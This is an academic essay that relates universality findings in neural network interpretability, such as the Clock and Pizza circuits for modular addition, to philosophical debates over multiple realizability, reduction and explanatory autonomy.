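A sceptic can object that the best-known examples of universality are the ones researchers were most likely to notice. Edge and curve detectors resemble cells that neuroscientists had already described in animals, and an engineer could derive something like them from the statistics of small image patches. Finding them in many networks is therefore weak evidence that networks also share detectors for dogs or trees, which depend more on the training photographs. Even high-low frequency detectors, which Olah and colleagues had not expected, are simple features.

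A second objection is that training data share a human origin even when they look diverse. People choose what to photograph and how to frame it, and they use cameras built to record the light humans can see. People write the text, mostly about things of human size that matter to them. If a vision model and a language model both represent cars, they may have learned how people photograph and describe cars, and a system with other senses might divide the world differently. The agreement that Huh and colleagues reported between vision and language models would then reflect human records of the world more than the world itself.

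A defender of convergence can reply that broader data would solve this problem. A network trained on photographs alone may differ from one trained on satellite images, but networks trained on both, along with medical scans and protein structures, should agree about much more. The sceptic can answer that people built the instruments that collected all this data and decided what to record, so more data widens the human sample without removing its bias. The sceptic can also point out that physical theories for different scales do not always fit together smoothly. Ray optics, for instance, predicts infinitely bright light where rays focus, and physicists need wave optics to describe what happens there. A network trained on data from every scale might therefore learn several separate schemes instead of a single model of reality.

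The point about instruments is a good reason not to assume that an alien, or a network trained only on sonar, would share the features of today's models. But it gives little support to the radical thesis, because networks that differ only in their random seed learn from the same data, whoever collected it. The point about physics supports the thesis even less, because two networks trained on the same data could learn the same patchwork.

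## What convergence implies for reduction and autonomy

Gresham's law holds for coins, banknotes and strings of wampum, so money is not a single physical kind. Yet to predict which of two silver coins people will hoard, an economist has to find out how much silver each contains. Once the economist knows that the coins have the same face value and that one contains more silver, they need no chemistry to explain why people hoard that one.

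Discussions of multiple realizability often run together three claims that come apart in this example:

- Identity: high-level kinds are identical to low-level kinds.
- Methodological autonomy: researchers can study the high level and ignore the mechanisms.
- Explanatory autonomy: a high-level explanation can be good without any mechanistic detail.

The claims of identity and methodological autonomy fail for money, but the claim of explanatory autonomy holds. Convergence among networks affects each of these claims differently, and a single finding can support both reduction and autonomy.

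### One reduction for each type of structure

In place of a single law linking pain to a physical state, Kim's local reductions use a restricted law for each type of structure:

S → (M ↔ P)

Under a restricted law, anything of structure type S is in mental state M when, and only when, it is in physical state P. A psychological theory reduces locally for S if we can derive its laws, as they apply to S, from physical laws and restricted laws of this form. In modular addition, S might be the constant-attention networks trained with p = 59, M the ability to add, and P the Pizza circuit. Networks with ordinary attention would need a separate law.

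Kim thought that local reductions would exist even if every person's brain worked differently, although they might then be too narrow to be worth studying. On this view, radical multiple realizability could make local reductions less useful without ruling them out. We can learn how useful they would be for neural networks by comparing networks trained from different random seeds.

Kim also argued that multiple realizability would deprive psychology of its general laws. His analogy is jade, a name that covers two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose geologists examine millions of pieces of jade and find that all are green, but then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. Similarly, if pain has different realizers in humans and Martians, confirming a law about pain in humans gives us no reason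 to expect it to hold for Martians. Psychology would break up into separate theories, one for each type of structure.

This is a problem for Fodor, who wanted psychology to have general laws that do not reduce to neurology. If Kim is right, psychology can have general laws only if psychological states have similar realizers, but that similarity would also make the laws reducible. Convergence would then support the case for general laws, even though it makes reduction easier.

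Kim's argument had some effect on his opponents. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, conceded that the argument from multiple realizability was flawed, but held that much of the case against reductionism survived. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, doubted that a law has to be about a single natural kind. The law that water boils above 100°C at a certain pressure also covers a long list of cases (101°C, 102°C and so on). Sober granted that water boils by the same process in each case, but saw no reason why a law must have such unity.

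Whether a generalization carries over from one realizer to another also depends on what it describes. Kim notes that people classify stones as jade by their hardness, colour and other visible properties, so jadeite and nephrite were bound to share those properties. Researchers likewise keep only the networks that have learned to add, so a finding about correct answers carries over from Pizza networks to Clock networks, but a finding about the effects of damage may not. If someone studied a hundred Pizza networks and found that each one fails on nearly opposite numbers when left with a single circle, they would still have no evidence about how Clock networks respond to the same damage.

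### Temperature

A property can have a huge number of realizers and still reduce. John Bickle's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the temperature of a gas, which physicists identify with the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. If a gas had only three molecules sharing nine indivisible units of energy, there would be 55 ways to divide the energy, such as 3, 3 and 3 or 0, 1 and 8, all with a mean of 3. A real gas has vastly more molecules and constantly changes from one arrangement to another. Its temperature therefore has different realizers within one system over time, as the radical thesis requires, yet it is a textbook case of reduction.

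The reduction is also local. Molecules in a solid can only vibrate in place, so temperature corresponds to a different quantity there. A vacuum can have a temperature even though it contains no molecules.

Reduction works for a gas because all the arrangements have something in common that physicists can describe in terms of molecules, and because other laws follow from it. For an ideal gas,

pressure × volume = ⅔ × number of molecules × mean kinetic energy

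Someone who knows the mean energy of a gas's molecules can predict its pressure without knowing which molecule has which energy. On Kim's account, jadeite and nephrite have no such common structure. The question for networks is whether their different weights are more like different arrangements of one gas or more like the two minerals.

### Reduction to a shared algorithm

Within one algorithm, many differences in weights are like differences between arrangements of the molecules in a gas. A Pizza network with 512 hidden units has more than 10^1,166 versions that differ only in the order of the units. In all of them, each unit reads and writes waves of the same frequency, and the angle doubles between its input and its output. We can describe this pattern in terms of weights and derive from it both the network's answers and its difficulty with nearly opposite numbers.

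An opponent of reduction can object that Pizza is itself a functional kind with many realizers, so explaining addition by Pizza only replaces one multiply realizable kind with another. Patricia Churchland answered a similar objection in 1986 by proposing functional theories at levels between single neurons and psychology. If very different brains shared a functional property at such a level, a psychological kind could reduce to that property despite the differences at lower levels. She required that the psychological theory apply only to things with that property.

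Addition modulo 59 fails this condition, because Clock networks and pocket calculators can do it too. Networks with constant attention come closer to meeting it, although some of those that Yip and colleagues trained did not show the full pattern. The result is a local reduction in two stages, in which the algorithm explains the ability and each network's weights explain how it carries out the algorithm.

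Whether this counts as a reduction depends partly on the definition, and Sober remarks that scientists mean "a thousand different things" by reductionism. The shared algorithm does not provide a reduction if that requires identity with a physical kind, but it does if reduction requires only that we can derive high-level regularities from lower-level facts. Under either definition, a shared algorithm makes one network a good guide to another, which the radical thesis was supposed to rule out.

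### Depth and breadth

In 1975, Putnam argued that high-level explanations are better than detailed ones. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side passes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across, because the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches. Putnam thought these dimensions explain the result, while an account of every molecule in the peg and the board would be a terrible explanation or none at all.

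Sober replied that giving someone more detail than they want is different from failing to explain. The peg's colour is irrelevant to whether it fits, but the arrangement of its molecules matters because it makes the peg rigid and gives it its shape. A general explanation has more breadth because it covers many cases in the same way, while a detailed one has more depth. Sober held that there is "no objective rule" for deciding which is better.

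His example of depth is cigarette smoke that always contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂. The risk for smokers in general is then an average of two risks:

P(cancer | smoking) = P(cancer | A₁) × P(A₁ | smoking) + P(cancer | A₂) × P(A₂ | smoking)

If, to use invented numbers, half of all smokers inhale A₁, which gives them a 30 percent risk, and half inhale A₂, which gives them a 10 percent risk, the general figure is 20 percent, which is wrong for every smoker. Sober calls the choice between the general and the detailed explanation a matter of taste, but a practical purpose can often settle it. If the two ingredients tend to cause tumours that need different treatments, as Sober supposes, a doctor has good reason to prefer the detailed explanation.

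Convergence reduces the conflict between depth and breadth. If 99 percent of smokers inhaled A₁, the general figure would be 29.8 percent, almost the same as the figure for A₁. Similarly, if nearly all networks used one circuit for a task, a description of that circuit would be both detailed and general. If each seed produced a different circuit, researchers would have to choose between a detailed explanation of one network and a vaguer one that fits them all.

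Sober does accept one kind of reductionism, which he thinks follows from the usual idea of multiple realizability. If a system's physical properties fix its higher-level ones, then adding the higher-level properties to a complete physical description cannot improve our predictions. This holds for a trained network. Its weights and input determine the score of every answer, so someone who has calculated the scores learns nothing more about them by hearing that the network uses the Pizza algorithm.

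That is true whether or not networks converge, and it does little to help us understand them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers know every weight exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still do not know how most networks work. Researchers have a complete low-level description from the start, and the hard part is finding the right coarser one.

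### Whether researchers can ignore mechanisms

McGrath and Russin accept that multiple realizability counts against identity, but deny that it allows psychologists to study the mind apart from its implementations. One of their targets is Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that neural networks could at best implement the symbolic systems psychologists already described, so psychologists could safely ignore the networks.

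McGrath and Russin reply that "not all implementation is 'mere'." If a language model turns out to implement rules of grammar, researchers could still learn from it which rules it uses and whether a learner has to start with some of them built in. Psychologists' descriptions of abilities such as planning and self-control leave much unspecified, so an implementation can correct or complete them. A single implementation can be informative in this way if researchers can interpret it in functional terms, regardless of how many others there could be.

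In the chess example, the shapes of the pieces help an observer work out the rules, but someone who already knows the rules learns nothing from the shapes. Modular addition shows that this exception is narrow, because even a complete description of what a system computes can leave open how the system computes it. Researchers knew the full rule for the right answer before they trained any network, but Nanda and colleagues had to look inside the networks to discover the Clock algorithm.

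McGrath and Russin acknowledge that their argument removes one reason for ignoring mechanisms and that there could be others. Polger and Shapiro reject the same defence of autonomy for a different reason. They think multiple realizability is too rare to explain why sciences such as psychology exist separately from physics.

If McGrath and Russin are right, researchers can justify looking inside networks without convergence, but convergence affects how much they gain by it. Suppose working out a circuit takes a month. If every seed produces a new circuit, understanding a thousand networks takes a thousand months. If seeds produce only two circuits and a quick test can tell them apart, it takes two months and a thousand quick tests. If the radical thesis is true, studying mechanisms could therefore take too long to be practical, though it would not be pointless in principle.

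Aizawa and Gillett observed that when scientists find a second realizer, they sometimes keep the high-level kind and sometimes split it into one kind for each realizer, depending on what their theories need. Researchers studying neural networks trained on modular addition have done both. Zhong and colleagues divided the networks into Clocks and Pizzas, while McCracken and colleagues grouped them under one general scheme. Both teams had to examine the mechanisms before they could decide.

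### Universality in physics

Explanatory autonomy needs a separate argument. In 1984 Pylyshyn described someone in the United States who sees a car accident, rushes to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. We can predict that the next digit will be 1 because we know the person wants help and the emergency number is 911. An account of the person's neurons and muscles would cover only one way of learning the number and one way of moving a finger. The more general explanation, that the person wants help and knows the number, is good because differences in learning and movement do not affect which digit comes next.

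Physicists call a similar phenomenon universality. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman 2017) begins with the example of rainbows. The size and shape of raindrops vary from shower to shower, but the spacing of the bows stays the same. If we explained each rainbow by describing its drops, we still wouldn't know why the pattern recurs despite the differences between the drops.

Batterman's main example is the behaviour of fluids near a critical point. In a kettle of boiling water, liquid and vapour are present together and have different densities. At higher temperatures and pressures the difference shrinks, and at the critical point it disappears. Just below that point,

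difference in density ∝ ((T_c − T)/T)^β

where T is the temperature and T_c is its value at the critical point. For water T_c is 647 kelvin and for carbon dioxide it is about 304, but the exponent β is the same, about 0.35. Halving the expression in brackets therefore reduces the difference in density by about 22 percent in either fluid. In 1945, the chemist E. A. Guggenheim plotted measurements for eight fluids on a common scale, and they fell on a single curve.

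Magnets follow the same law, with magnetization in place of the difference in density and an exponent that is the same within experimental error. The exponent depends on a system's number of dimensions and its symmetry, not on the details of its atoms. In a thin magnetic film, which has two dimensions, β is about 1/8, so the same halving reduces the magnetization by only about 8 percent. But gradually changing the forces between atoms from those in nickel to those in iron would leave the exponent the same. Batterman treats this stability as the defining mark of universality.

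Reutlinger, in *Why is there Universal Macro Behavior*, notes that what physicists call universality is more familiar to philosophers as multiple realizability. In physics, the word therefore refers to multiple realizability, but in interpretability it refers to evidence against multiple realizability. Researchers in both fields call something universal if it recurs across different systems, but they apply the word to different levels. Physicists find the same large-scale behaviour in systems with different components, while interpretability researchers find the same internal parts in different networks that behave alike.

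A shared algorithm is universal both as a mechanism and as a pattern. It supports a reduction of the ability to add because it is a common mechanism behind that ability. Since the same pattern also appears in networks with very different weights, it supports the autonomy of explanations that mention the algorithm and leave out the weights.

Batterman's stability test also helps show what is universal about these networks. Zhong and colleagues' gradual change from constant to ordinary attention resembles the imagined change from nickel to iron. The general scheme survives this change, but the choice between Clock and Pizza does not, so only the scheme is universal across these designs. The analogy with physics is limited because nobody has a theory of neural networks in general comparable to the renormalization group, which physicists use to explain why atomic details stop mattering near a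 critical point. This method describes a system at larger and larger scales and tracks which details drop out.

### How autonomy and reduction fit together

Universality can support both reduction and autonomy only if the two are compatible, and Woodward (2023), in *Batter (Man)ing Fundamentalism*, argues that they are. Woodward calls a theory autonomous to the extent that it can explain what it is meant to explain without information from another theory. If every psychological property were identical to a neural one, and the laws of psychology exactly mirrored those of neurobiology, psychology would be perfectly reducible. It would also be trivially autonomous, because it would already contain everything that neurobiology could add.

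For more realistic cases, Woodward proposes holding the high-level facts fixed and changing the low-level ones in every way compatible with them. If the outcome stays the same, the low-level details are irrelevant to it, given the high-level facts. The details still matter, however, because changing them enough would also change the high-level facts.

Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. The equations for fluid flow do not mention molecules, but a physicist using them has to supply the fluid's viscosity, which depends on its molecules. *Autonomy generalised* similarly treats autonomy as partial, with some lower-level details mattering and others not. A network's frequencies play much the same role as viscosity. The formula for Pizza is the same in every network that uses it, but a researcher has to measure a network's frequencies before using the formula to predict what that network will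 do.

*Universality Reduced* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about Batterman's own example. The renormalization group explanation of universality assumes that a system near a critical point looks the same at every scale, and the paper argues that physicists can explain why in lower-level terms. The explanation of universality therefore reduces, but the paper recommends keeping the higher-level version.

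### Five levels of modular addition

The table applies these distinctions to modular addition, from the coarsest description to the finest.

| Level | Do trained networks agree? | What an explanation at this level predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output function: the answer is a + b mod p | Yes, because researchers keep only networks that have learned the task | The answer to every pair of numbers |
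| General scheme: add up waves and choose the answer with the highest total | Mostly, although some networks remain unexplained | Removing the waves the network relies on will ruin its answers |
| Clock or Pizza | Often within one design, less often between designs | Whether a network left with one circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers |
| Frequencies | Rarely | Which numbers are nearly opposite on each circle |
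| Weights | No | The exact score of every answer, and the effect of removing any one unit |

Suppose a researcher removes every circle except the one with frequency 17 from a network with p = 59. The researcher can't tell from the input-output function which answers will now be wrong. If the network uses Pizza, the researcher can expect errors on numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle, and the frequency shows that these include 26 and 0. Once the algorithm and the frequency are known, further details about the weights add little to the prediction, so an explanation that gives both is largely autonomous from those details.

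A different question can require more detail. Sager and colleagues' experiment showed that predicting the effect of deleting neurons at random requires knowing how widely a network distributes the computation across its neurons. None of the first four levels specifies this. The same explanation is therefore autonomous for a question about nearly opposite numbers but not for one about random deletion.

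Claims at different levels also require different evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one that also matches its activations step by step. A claim about a network's input-output function only has to match the outputs, but a claim that the network uses Clock or Pizza has to match the activations too. Yip and colleagues' network shows why this is necessary, since it produced scores like a Clock's while doubling angles like a Pizza.

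Identity claims are most plausible between neighbouring levels and within one design. "Adds modulo 59" is not identical to any single set of weights, but for networks of a given design it may correspond closely to one algorithm. The radical thesis is best supported at the two lowest levels, where training with a new seed nearly always gives a different result. But the formula stays the same, so studying one network still helps explain another.

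Researchers can fill in only part of such a table for larger models. They know the function and general scheme of induction heads, but not how far the agreement between models extends to the weights.
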